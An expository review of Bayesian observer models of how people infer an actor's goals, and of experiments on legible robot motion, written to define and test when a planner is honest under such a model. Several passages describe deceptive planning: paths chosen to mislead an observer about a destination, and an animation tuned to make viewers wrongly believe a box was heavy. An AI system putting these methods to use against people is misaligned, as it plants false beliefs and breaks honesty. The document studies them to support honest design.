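# How people infer goals and beliefs from behavior, and where Bayesian observer models fail

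## Observer models and what it means for a planner to be honest under one

When a robot arm reaches across a table toward two cups, a person watching usually guesses which cup it is going for well before the hand arrives, and revises that guess as the hand moves. People read other people in the same way. When a pedestrian slows at the curb, for example, a driver concludes that she means to cross. Cognitive scientists study how people make these judgments. Roboticists use the findings to program robots to choose their movements partly by what a watcher will conclude from them.

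The planner, the program that chooses the movements, has no access to the watcher's thoughts. It works from an observer model, a mathematical description of how a watcher turns behavior into beliefs about the actor. A planner that must not create false beliefs depends heavily on this model. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) points out that an AI system can mislead people without telling them anything, either by doing things they see and misinterpret or by changing the world without their knowledge. In one of the paper's simulated kitchens, the robot's shortest path knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, and a human who comes in later assumes the floor is dry and slips. The robot learned to go around the sign because its reward included how well the human would fare afterwards. But the method contained no explicit description of the human's beliefs, so it had no direct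 way to penalize a false one. The paper lists such a description as an open problem and adds that it should be psychologically accurate.

### From a movement to a belief

The person reasons roughly that a robot wanting the left cup would have little reason to swing right, so this one, which swung right, probably wants the right cup. This is called inverse planning, which means inferring goals or beliefs by asking which of them would have led a planning actor to behave as it did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned the idea into a quantitative model of human judgment in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They stress that the problem has no unique solution because any short movement fits many goals, so the watcher has to rely on her own expectations too.

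Bayes' rule states how those expectations and the movement combine:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the belief before the robot moves. P(path | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a robot with that goal would have moved this way. The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief after seeing the path. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values calculated for each cup on the right-hand side must be scaled to add up to 1.

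The likelihood depends on a model of how the actor behaves. The model has to allow for mistakes, because an observer who expected only perfect movement would have to treat every slight wobble as impossible. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational actor, who takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the actor's assumed reliability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how raising β from zero to infinity moves the actor from completely random choices to always optimal ones.

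Baker and colleagues apply this rule to each single step. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, apply it to whole routes, which gives a simpler formula. Suppose the watcher thinks that the probability of a complete route to a cup falls off as exp(−β × cost), where the cost might just be length. The likelihood of the movement so far is then the share of all routes to that cup, weighted by their probability, that begin with this movement. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by a constant times the term for its best route. The constants cancel, and what remains is

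P(goal | path) ∝ prior × exp(−β × extra cost)

Extra cost is how much longer or costlier the route to that goal becomes because of the movement seen so far, compared with the best route from the start. (Dragan and Srinivasa write the formula without β, which amounts to choosing units of cost in which β is 1.)

Both cups stand 1 m from where the hand starts and about 0.8 m from each other, and the robot is reaching for cup A. Its hand has traveled 0.5 m, swinging wide of A on the side away from B, and is now 0.7 m from A and 1.1 m from B. The total route would be 1.2 m to A or 1.6 m to B, which is 0.2 m or 0.6 m longer than going straight there. With equal priors and a β of 5 per meter, a route 0.2 m longer than the best one is about 0.37 times as probable. The log-odds for A, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), are 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 2, so P(A) = 0.88 and P(B) = 0.12. Moving half a meter straight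 toward A would have left P(B) at 0.22, which is why a robot trying to show its goal takes the wider path.

The 0.5 m already traveled counts equally toward both routes, so it cancels. Masters and Sardina (2017) use this in *Deceptive Path-Planning*. Under such a formula, the observer's belief depends only on where the actor is now relative to the start and the goals, so a planner can compute the belief for every location before anyone moves. The modeled observer therefore reaches the same conclusion whether the hand moved in a smooth arc or hesitated and doubled back before reaching the same point, and it is not at all clear that a real person would.

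### What the formula assumes

The formula is short because seven assumptions stand behind it, and each of them could be false on its own.

The watcher considers a fixed set of goals that includes the true one, in this case cup A and cup B. Only the difference between the extra distances for the two goals affects the result. If the robot adds ten meters of aimless waving to the reach above, the extra distances become 10.2 m and 10.6 m, and P(A) is still 0.88. A real person would have concluded long before then that the robot was broken. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, address this by adding the hypothesis that the robot is following some model the watcher has not thought of. They give it a small prior and spread its likelihood evenly over all behaviors, so its probability rises when every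 explicit hypothesis fits badly.

The planner also needs the watcher's prior. Dragan and Srinivasa allow a uniform prior when no better information is available, and Masters and Sardina assume equal priors. But someone who has watched this robot fetch cup B every morning for a month starts out favoring cup B, and her posterior odds are proportional to her prior odds.

The observer model also needs a theory of how the actor plans: what counts as cost, how reliable the actor is, and how fast probability falls as cost rises. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form from a few axioms. The main one is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, regardless of what other actions are available. With three actions, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c,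 so the function has to turn sums of differences into products. If better actions must also be more probable, only an exponential meets these conditions. The main axiom fails when actions are near-duplicates. If a robot has three equally good reaches, two of them leftward and differing by a millimeter, the formula puts two thirds of the probability on the left. Pitis also proposes the axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence about what people expect of a robot.

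Comparing plans by the difference in their costs is also a choice. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) instead divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. With this ratio, a 0.2 m detour counts for more in a short reach than in a long one.

The fourth assumption is that the watcher perceives the movement accurately. In the example, she has to notice a 0.4 m difference between two detours from across a table, and the arm may be hiding one of the cups. Some planners now allow for observers with limited visibility. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents one that otherwise uses Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model.

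Fifth, she updates correctly. Her new belief is the one Bayes' rule gives for her prior and likelihoods, with no evidence ignored or counted twice.

Sixth, she attributes the right beliefs to the robot. Baker and colleagues state that their model covers a special case, in which the actor can perceive all of its surroundings and its beliefs therefore match the facts. If a jug hides cup B from the robot's camera, a reach toward A no longer shows that the robot prefers A, since it may not know that B exists. An observer who can see both cups has to take this into account.

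The last assumption is that the actor isn't performing for an audience. Sreedharan and colleagues say that the human in their framework may have no expectation that the robot can model her, which lets them avoid a regress of beliefs about beliefs. But a planner that uses an observer model does choose its movements for the observer, so the assumption describes her correctly only as long as she doesn't suspect this. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a person who knows the robot is trying to communicate may be more tolerant of odd detours.

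### Two limits on false belief

A planner is honest under its observer model if its behavior keeps the modeled observer's false beliefs within a set limit, regardless of what real people come to believe. This limit is a constraint on the plan, separate from the robot's goal. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (2018) similarly treats an observer's inferences as conditions that a plan must satisfy, whereas earlier work made communication part of the score that the planner maximizes.

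The limit can apply to level, so that the total probability placed on false goals must stay below a fixed number, or to rank, so that no false goal may ever be the most probable one. The rank limit is close to what Masters and Sardina call a truthful step, a location where the real goal is strictly more probable than any other. They wanted to avoid such steps. In their example, the planner for a convoy with an important passenger and five possible destinations wants to keep an assassin guessing as long as possible.

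In the two-cup example with a level limit of 0.25, the planner counts as honest because the modeled observer assigns a probability of 0.12 to cup B, the only false goal. The planner also satisfies the rank limit, since the observer considers cup A more likely.

Before the hand moves, equal priors give cup B a probability of 0.5, so no robot could meet a level limit of 0.25 from the start. Masters and Sardina's scheme has the same problem, because with equal priors every path in it is deceptive at its start. A usable limit therefore has to apply from some point in the movement onward, or only to the belief that the movement itself has produced. With β at 5 per meter, the probability of B falls below 0.25 once the extra path length for B exceeds that for A by 0.22 m.

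With two cups, any level limit of one half or less also guarantees the rank limit. With more cups, the rank limit can hold even when most of the modeled observer's belief is on the wrong cups. If the observer gives the true cup 0.30 and each of four others 0.175, the true cup ranks first, but 70 percent of the belief is on the others. The two limits also depend differently on β. With equal priors, the extra costs alone determine the order of the goals, and β affects only how far apart their probabilities are. A planner with the wrong β can therefore still get the ranking right, but it will get the levels wrong.

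### If the model is wrong

Both limits apply to a number that the planner computes, not to the watcher's actual belief, so the planner can satisfy them even when nobody is watching. The watcher's own probability for cup B is 0.12 plus whatever error the model makes for her, on this path, at this moment. If that error might be as large as 0.3, nobody can say that her belief is below 0.25, yet the planner is still just as honest under its model. The calculation would not reveal the error, because it gives 0.12 whatever she thinks.

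An observer model that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner, because the planner doesn't sample paths at random but chooses those that do well under the model. If the model is too optimistic about some kind of odd movement, a search for good paths will tend to find that movement. Dragan and Srinivasa found this problem in their own optimizer, which in some scenes could raise the modeled legibility of a motion (how early and how surely a watcher can work out its goal) by making it ever more roundabout. They responded by limiting the search to motions below a maximum cost, a "trust region" outside which they do not rely on the model. Persiani and Hellström describe the general problem in terms of nested models. The planner estimates the observer's model of the planner, and the observer's model may itself be inaccurate. If it differs enough from the model the planner actually uses,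 people may not find the plan legible.

The same mathematics can also serve a planner that intends to deceive. In Sreedharan and colleagues' framework, a behavior is deceptive to the degree that it lowers the observer's probability for the true model, which is the legibility score with its sign reversed. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses an observer model with the same components, a prior over goals and a parameter for how inefficient the observer expects the agent to be, to mislead the observer. Determining whether a planner is honest toward people requires examining each part of the observer model.

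### Two different complaints about the model

Critics of these models often conflate two claims. The first is that people don't combine prior and evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The second is that people do follow Bayes' rule, but assume something other than Boltzmann rationality about how robots or people behave.

There is decent evidence that the second claim can be true without the first. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Bayesian observer but changes the actor into one who may confuse similar goals, plan with limited effort or slip in carrying out an action. This version explained people's goal inferences better than the alternatives in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and in a block-stacking task. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) reports that exact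 inverse planning departs from human judgment when many plans lead to the same goal, and that adding a preference for predictable plans gives a closer match. In engineering, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) calls the assumption of near-optimal behavior "false in fundamental ways" and also inverts a better model of the actor, one with limited attention.

A single judgment is usually not enough to distinguish the two claims. Suppose the watcher of the two cups reports a probability of 0.62 for A, where the formula gives 0.88. Her log-odds are 0.5 instead of 2. This would happen if she thought the robot was sloppy, with a β of 1.25 per meter, and updated flawlessly, but also if she agreed that β is 5 and moved only a quarter as far as the evidence warrants. Sreedharan and colleagues in effect accept this when they let a low β stand for both the observer's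 view of the agent and her own difficulty in telling similar plans apart. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs another measurement, such as her estimate of how often the robot wanders on its way to a cup she already knows is its goal.

This distinction determines how to repair the model. If people hold a different theory of the actor than the model assumes, the planner can replace the likelihood and keep everything else, including both honesty limits. If people don't update by Bayes' rule, the posterior is the wrong quantity to limit, and someone has to work out what should replace it.

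A planner doesn't need people to do Bayesian calculations in their heads. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) acknowledges that people probably don't perceive social behavior at a glance through inverse planning, which takes many simulations per judgment, and that they may often use simple heuristics instead. This isn't a problem for an observer model as long as the heuristics give the same answers as the model on the paths the robot takes.

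## How well the standard model predicts people's judgments

In many studies, the Bayesian account's predictions correlate with people's average ratings, and it usually predicts them better than simpler rules do. The first detailed evidence came from three experiments that Baker and colleagues ran with volunteers at MIT.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues told 16 people they would watch members of an intelligent alien species moving toward goals. Each alien was a small circle on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, seen from above, and it left a trail so participants didn't have to remember its path. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, and a wall extended from the bottom edge. The animation stopped partway through, and participants picked the likeliest goal and rated the other two relative to it, on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". Baker and colleagues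 scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged them for each of 99 displays.

In some displays the wall had a gap, which made it possible to test whether people consider routes the alien could have taken but didn't. An alien that walks around a solid wall may be going to A or to B. A gap in the wall provides a shortcut to B, so an alien that walks around anyway is probably not going to B. People rated B as a less likely goal when there was a gap, although the alien's movements were the same.

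The paper compares four models. All of them assume that the alien prefers short routes but sometimes strays, and they differ in how they treat its goals. In the fixed-goal model, the alien keeps one goal throughout. In the changing-goal model, it switches goals with probability γ after each step. The subgoal model allows one stop on the way to the goal. The last-step rule is a simple heuristic that the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved toward.

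In the changing-goal model, the observer moves her belief a fraction γ of the way back to the prior before each new step, so older evidence gradually counts for less. Suppose she gives goal A a probability of 0.90, with equal priors on the three goals. With γ at 0.25, the value that best fit people's judgments in this experiment, that probability falls to 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.76 before she takes the next step into account. The model is the same as the fixed-goal model when γ is 0 and the last-step rule when γ is 1.

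In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien. They then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point: a direct path, or one through a spot where it had seemed to stop off before. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

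| Model | Goal judged during the movement | Goal judged afterwards | Next path predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model best predicted people's judgments in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did best in the third. The fixed-goal model did badly, and it failed completely in the third experiment because it always predicted the direct path. This is relevant to robots because Dragan and Srinivasa's formula also assumes one fixed goal, so it doesn't account for the order of the movements. That order matters if people think that goals can change.

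Some of the aliens went around a wall with a gap, which suggested their goal was A, and then turned toward B. People quickly switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still favored A. A robot reaching for A could end up in the same position if it made its goal clear early and then had to swerve toward B to avoid a jug. Its movement would still be honest under a fixed-goal model, but people watching might well think it wanted B.

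In the first experiment, the last-step rule's correlation with people's judgments was 0.96, within 0.01 of the best model's. The latest step points to the same goal as the whole path in most displays, so a model that wrongly ignores the earlier path can still score well. Baker and colleagues therefore looked separately at moments when the latest step fitted goals A and B equally well but the earlier path didn't. In an example they show, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap. The last-step rule rated the two about equally.

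### From choices to preferences

People are good at finding short routes, so mazes may be an easy case for a model that assumes efficient actors. Jern and colleagues (2017) used a task less like navigation, which *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items, and ranked the choices by how strongly each showed that the person wanted one particular item, X. They didn't know how much the person valued any item, so they had to rely on the structure of each choice. For example, someone who gives up both A and B to get X seems to want X more than someone who gives up only A.

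The items were candies for some participants and electric shocks for others. The reasoning changes with shocks, because accepting one shock to avoid two others shows very little about that particular shock.

The model assumes the chooser is Boltzmann-rational and infers the value of each item from the choice. Jern and colleagues used it to rank the choices in two ways: by the expected value of item X and by the probability that X was the chooser's favorite. Both rankings correlated with people's rankings at 0.98 for candies, and at 0.90 and 0.93, respectively, for shocks. A simpler measure, how improbable the choice was beforehand, correlated at only 0.76 for candies and 0.61 for shocks.

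People's own choices look much less rational. Liu and colleagues analyzed 9,831 problems from a large dataset of choices between two gambles. They compared how often people picked each gamble with the choices of a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability), and found a correlation of 0.48.

The 0.98 and the 0.48 aren't directly comparable. They come from different people doing different tasks, and a rule that always gives a definite answer can't correlate perfectly with percentages between 0 and 100. Turning down a risky gamble with a slightly higher expected value also isn't necessarily irrational. More direct evidence comes from a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, cited by Liu and colleagues, which found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. So observers do seem to expect more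 rationality from others than people show. An engineer who estimated β from people's actual choices would probably set it too low to predict how people interpret one another. Neither dataset shows whether people attribute as much rationality to robots.

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, whose predictions reflected the same assumption. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was prompted to reason step by step about the 47 choices, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. When asked to predict which gambles people would choose, it nearly always picked the option with the higher expected value.

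### Animations planned against the model

The tests so far used the observer model to explain people's reactions to movements that somebody else chose. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test of the model because it uses the model to choose the movements. A planner searches for actions that would lead an inverse planner to the intended conclusions.

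Chandra and colleagues' animations show a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen with a pink tile and a green tile. The cheese wants to reach one of the tiles, but it is so weak that only 60 percent of its moves succeed. The robot can push it. An ordinary planner gives the robot an attitude (helpful, hostile or indifferent) and lets it act efficiently, but viewers can find the resulting behavior hard to interpret. For example, a helpful robot has nothing to do if the cheese is already where it wants to be. Chandra and colleagues' planner instead looks for a sequence in which the modeled observer assigns the highest possible probability to the intended attitude, such as "helping", at every step.

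They showed both kinds of animation to 98 people and asked what the robot was doing. When the robot was supposed to be helping, 73 percent of answers were correct for the animations planned against the observer model and 6 percent for the ordinary ones. For hindering, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. People recognized indifference about equally well in both (73 and 75 percent), since the characters in the ordinary animations often ignored each other.

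A second test used the method to mislead viewers about the weight of a box. The planner adjusted the movements of a hopping lamp dragging a light box up a hill so that the observer model would infer that the box was heavy. When 35 viewers compared this with the lamp dragging an equally light box normally, they judged the pretending lamp's box to be heavier in 95.7 percent of comparisons. They also judged it heavier than a box that really was five times as heavy in 68.6 percent of comparisons. The observer model must capture a good deal about how people interpret movement, since the planner could use it to give viewers a specific false belief.

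Chandra and colleagues had to extend the kitchen model before they could search with it. Earlier researchers had tested it only on hand-made animations with rational characters, but a search can produce much stranger behavior. They added the hypothesis that a character is moving at random, and a tiny chance at every turn that its goals have changed. The extended model predicted the direction of people's beliefs better than their strength. In the helping animation that the paper analyzes in detail, the modeled observer is confident almost from the start, but across all the helping animations, 27 percent of viewers' answers were something other than helping.

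### What the 2026 experiments add

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models an actor that has a body, moves slightly imprecisely and lives in a world with gravity, whereas Baker and colleagues' alien was a dot without hands or weight. In the newer model, a plan becomes exponentially less probable as the energy of its movements increases. This lets the model find plans that a purely geometric planner would miss, such as pulling out one block so that the blocks resting on it drop into place.

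Shah and colleagues ran three experiments with 60 people each. The model's correlation with average ratings was 0.88 when people inferred a builder's goal or first action, 0.93 when they judged whether the builder had used one hand or two, and 0.91 when they rated the difficulty of an obstacle course. It did better than a version without physics, several heuristics and ChatGPT 5. People also tended to answer faster when the model favored one option more strongly (correlations of −0.54 and −0.59), which is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the ratings.

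*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse planning to everyday stories. In one story, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito instead of fetching a knife. Readers judged how much the pair wanted the food, how close their relationship was, or how far away the knife was. The model adds a penalty for the discomfort of sharing, which is smaller in closer relationships. It correctly predicted that readers would treat biting from the same burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy when a knife was hard to get. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the average change in readers' beliefs in each condition. Using the weights fitted to the food stories, the model also predicted judgments about stories involving things like shared beds and confided secrets, with a correlation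 of 0.98.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines when people choose to watch someone else. Players in a game need an amulet and don't know which wizard has it. They can search for it themselves or pay a small price to watch another character who may know. The model infers what the other character wants, then calculates whether watching is worth the price. Ying and colleagues set all its parameters in advance, without fitting any to people's behavior. The correlations between its predictions and how long people watched ranged from 0.90 to 0.95.

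### What a high correlation leaves open

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and it doesn't change if one set is shifted or stretched. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 to a false goal on four paths, while people assign 0.275, 0.30, 0.325 and 0.35. The correlation is 1. But with a level limit of 0.25, the planner is honest under its model on all four paths, even though people's actual beliefs exceed the limit every time.

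When there are only two goals, people's answers could easily be half as far from 0.5 as the model's. Their probability for the false goal would then be 0.25 plus half the model's, so they would give it at least 0.25 even after a movement for which the model's probability was 0. No path could satisfy the limit for these people. The rank limit would still hold on all four paths, because they never give the false goal more than 0.35.

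A level limit therefore needs calibration, which means agreement in the size of the probabilities as well as their pattern. Ying and colleagues report a measure of this kind, Lin's concordance coefficient:

2 × covariance / (variance of model + variance of people + (difference in means)²)

Unlike correlation, concordance reaches 1 only if the two sets of numbers are identical. For the four paths above, it is 0.08. Ying and colleagues' full model scored 0.89. A version that ignored the other character's goals had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67 with people's judgments in the first two experiments, but its concordance over all four experiments was no higher than 0.21.

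The older correlations are less informative about whether people's judgments match the model's in size. In Baker and colleagues' first two experiments, the three probabilities add up to 1 for both people and model. People therefore can't give higher numbers than the model for every option, but their answers could still be closer to one third than the model's. For the third experiment, Baker and colleagues standardized the model's log-odds before comparing them with ratings. This removed the log-odds' overall level and spread, so the correlation of 0.96 is not evidence of calibration. Neither is Jern and colleagues' 0.98, which compares only the order of the choices.

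Most of these figures also describe averages over people. An average probability of 0.20 for a false goal could mean that everyone gives it 0.20, or that four people in five give it 0.05 and the fifth gives it 0.80. In the second case, the planner breaks both limits for the fifth person. Individual differences can be large. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, differences between experimental conditions, including the choice of story, accounted for only 24 to 50 percent of the variation in individual answers. Even a perfect model of the averages would not explain the rest, which was variation within the same condition.

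Baker and colleagues picked the β that best matched people's judgments in each experiment. For the best-performing models, it was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The researchers suggest that people assumed a more erratic alien in the second experiment partly because they had read in the instructions that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. The drop from 2 to 0.5 is large, since cutting β to a quarter in the two-cup example raises the probability of the wrong cup from 0.12 to 0.38.

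Baker and colleagues also found that a wide range of parameter values gave nearly the best correlation. This makes the overall pattern more trustworthy, but it also means that a high correlation does little to determine β. That is a problem for a planner with a level limit, which needs a value for β before anyone starts watching.

### Could a Bayesian model fail?

A modeler can choose a Bayesian model's prior, the possible goals, the penalty for each action and the reliability of the actor. If people's judgments don't fit an efficient actor, the modeler can switch to one who plans only a few steps ahead. Critics object that with this much freedom, some version will fit any pattern of judgments, so a good fit is very weak evidence for the model.

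Some of the evidence above is open to this objection. Baker and colleagues needed different goal models for different experiments. Chen and colleagues examined their model's errors and then added a rule that gives certain alternative actions more weight. They had also preregistered the probability that the model assigns to individual answers as their main measure, but later made correlation the main measure. On the original measure, their original model had no clear advantage in two of the six experiments over a model that ignored the discomfort of sharing.

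The usual defense is that Bayesian inference is a framework, while experiments test particular models built within it, and those can fail, as the fixed-goal model did with its −0.03. Baker and colleagues also guarded against overfitting. They used cross-validation, which scores a model on data not used to fit it. They also calculated which goal model an ideal Bayesian learner would choose from the displays alone, without any human ratings. This calculation penalizes flexibility, because a model that allows many different paths assigns less probability to each. In all three experiments, the learner chose the model that best matched people's judgments.

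I find this a good answer to the charge that the models can explain anything.

A good fit is less useful to a planner if the goal model was chosen after seeing people's responses, because a planner has to choose its model beforehand. Ying and colleagues set everything in their model in advance. It predicted which situations would lead people to watch more, but people watched more than it predicted in all four experiments.

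## Experiments with robots that move to show their goal

Research on legible motion tests the observer model the same way Chandra and colleagues' animations do. A planner searches for the path that lets the modeled observer recognize the goal soonest. A robot then follows that path, and people say where they think the robot is going.

Legible motion shows the goal early, so the planner looks for a path with a high posterior, P(goal | path). For predictable motion, it looks for the path a watcher would expect if she already knew the goal, which is one with a high likelihood, P(path | goal). These aims can conflict, because the most predictable reach to a cup is straight, while the wide swing in the two-cup example shows the goal sooner but would surprise a watcher who already knew it.

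### A score with no natural stopping point

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), built the planner that many later studies use or compare themselves with. It scores a path by the average probability that the modeled observer gives to the true goal, counting early moments more:

score = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

The weight T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, shrinks to zero by the end, when any path makes its goal obvious. The planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly shifts it by small amounts in whatever direction raises the score. Nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate, and Dragan points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) that the wide swing resulted from the mathematics.

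The planner tends toward ever wider detours because it measures cost as half the squared speed, added up over the movement. With two goals, this makes the log-odds for the true goal rise in proportion to how far the hand has moved in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one, so moving further out always improves the score. Measuring cost by path length instead would limit the log-odds. In the two-cup example, the cups are 0.8 m apart, so the hand can never be more than 0.8 m closer to one than to the other. The log-odds therefore can't exceed 5 × 0.8 = 4, which puts P(A) at 0.98 at most.

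Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that real watchers would at some point stop comparing the two goals and conclude that the robot was malfunctioning, so they added the trust region, a limit on a path's total cost. Once a path reaches the limit, the planner can still reshape it but can't increase its cost.

### Seven levels of exaggeration

If the model were right everywhere, loosening the limit would never make the motion less legible, since the planner would have more paths to choose from. Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to human viewers to rise at first and then fall as the limit loosened. They made seven videos of a dot heading for one of two goals. One showed the most predictable path (level 0), and the others showed the planner's best path under cost limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online, showed each person one video, and kept 297 responses after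 removing incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check.

The viewers stopped the video as soon as they felt confident and then named the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier the viewer stopped. The video was slow, lasting 28 seconds, so that differences in reaction time would hardly matter.

This score combines correctness and speed, which suits a robot designed for quick cooperation but makes honesty hard to judge. A low average could mean that people had a false belief and named the wrong goal early on, or that they had no false belief and answered correctly after waiting.

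Paths at every exaggeration level from 20 upward were significantly more legible than the predictable path. Average measured legibility peaked at level 40. From there up to level 320 it didn't improve, although the model's own score kept rising, and it didn't fall significantly either, contrary to the prediction.

The average was hard to interpret because, at the highest levels, individual people either guessed near the beginning or waited until the end. The method therefore gave almost no information about what they believed in the middle, so Dragan and Srinivasa ran a follow-up with 90 people, who saw the first half of the movement at level 0, 40 or 320. The participants named a goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed that the robot was heading for neither goal.

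Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against it, was lower at 320 than at 40. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for this comparison, which must be a misprint, since t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.) Belief in "neither goal" was higher at 320 (p < 0.001).

Most viewers at level 320 still named the right goal when they had to pick one. The stop-the-video question would count them as correctly informed, even if they suspected that the robot was going somewhere else entirely. The model has no place for this suspicion, because it divides all of its probability between the two listed goals. As the path swings wider, the modeled observer becomes surer of the true goal, so a planner can satisfy both the level limit and the rank limit while real viewers increasingly believe something false. (Why people come up with goals that nobody listed is a question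 for the next section.)

The trust region prevents this only by keeping the planner away from such paths. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it doesn't repair the model, which still can't predict what people infer from very strange movements. A planner also couldn't simply reuse the cost limit of 40 elsewhere, because they found it by testing people on one scene with one moving dot. A robot in a new kitchen would need another study, or a good reason to think that the old limit still applies.

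### What the watcher can see

The planner above also assumes that the observer knows exactly where the hand is in three dimensions. Someone sitting beside the robot barely notices a swing to the right if it mostly moves the hand toward or away from her. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), project the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees, and score possible paths there. From the side, the more distant of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the revised planner raises the hand to show that the robot is reaching for that bottle.

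The researchers tested both planners on a simulated robot arm and collected 189 usable responses from a side view and 89 from a view between the side and the front. Only 20 percent of guesses were right when the motion was planned for an observer who could see everything, compared with 44 percent when it was planned for the actual view.

Guessing between two bottles would be right about half the time. Unless many people gave some other answer, a rate of 20 percent means that most viewers thought the arm was going for the wrong bottle, even though the planner had chosen the path for its clarity. This is the most worrying result in the legibility literature for anyone who wants an honest planner. Here, a planner could satisfy both limits for an observer who sees everything, and most real viewers would still think the wrong goal was the most likely one. Planning for the right viewpoint raised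 the rate a lot, but only to 44 percent, which is still poor.

In a simpler test with a dot seen from the side (196 responses), the viewpoint-based path scored better overall, but scores for both paths dropped near the end, when the dot moved down toward its goal. Several viewers wrote that it "appeared to be changing goals". Moving up in the image had suggested the distant goal, so moving down suggested the near one. A planner that checks its honesty limit only early in the movement would miss this problem.

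The model did better when an obstacle hid part of the route. Nikolaidis and colleagues covered part of the scene with a gray region that had a small window in it. A planner that took the region into account sent its dot past the window, while the ordinary planner's dot missed the window. In 94 responses, people were better at judging the goal of the dot that passed the window while the region hid most of the route, but the difference nearly disappeared once both dots had come out. The model had predicted this pattern, because its formula takes into account where the robot reappears but not the route it took while hidden.

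### Straight paths, curved paths and clutter

In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tested ten rival methods of scoring legibility on eight hand-designed reaches. Legibility studies usually compare a new planner's best path with an older one's, in a single scene. The 640 participants each watched one reach by a real robot arm, in clips that stopped after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the movement, and guessed which of three objects it was reaching for. The researchers then compared each method's ranking of the clips with the share of people who guessed correctly.

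Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, far below the 0.97 that Baker and colleagues' best model reached with aliens in a maze. Part of the gap reflects how the methods were designed and tested rather than how people think. Wallkotter and colleagues took the parameters from the original papers without fitting them to the new scene. Several methods also subtract points for long paths, but longer clips are easier to judge because they show more of the movement, so these methods had negative correlations. Dragan and Srinivasa's score averages the observer's belief over the whole clip, while participants reported only what they thought at the end. The best method that doesn't rely on human ratings mainly considers the direction of the hand's movement.

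The guesses are direct evidence about false beliefs. People initially misread one path that the researchers had designed to be confusing, but they also misread one that wasn't meant to confuse them. On a third path, accuracy dropped halfway through and then recovered.

In a second test, 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three angles. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with people's accuracy, because it favored the straighter of two paths and people found the other one clearer. Since there were only two paths, the negative correlation reflects a single wrong comparison, which is weak evidence against the score in general.

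*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018), however, describes an earlier study in which straight motion expressed a robot's intent better than curved motion designed to be legible. In a later comparison, no single style was best, and straight paths could do as well as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

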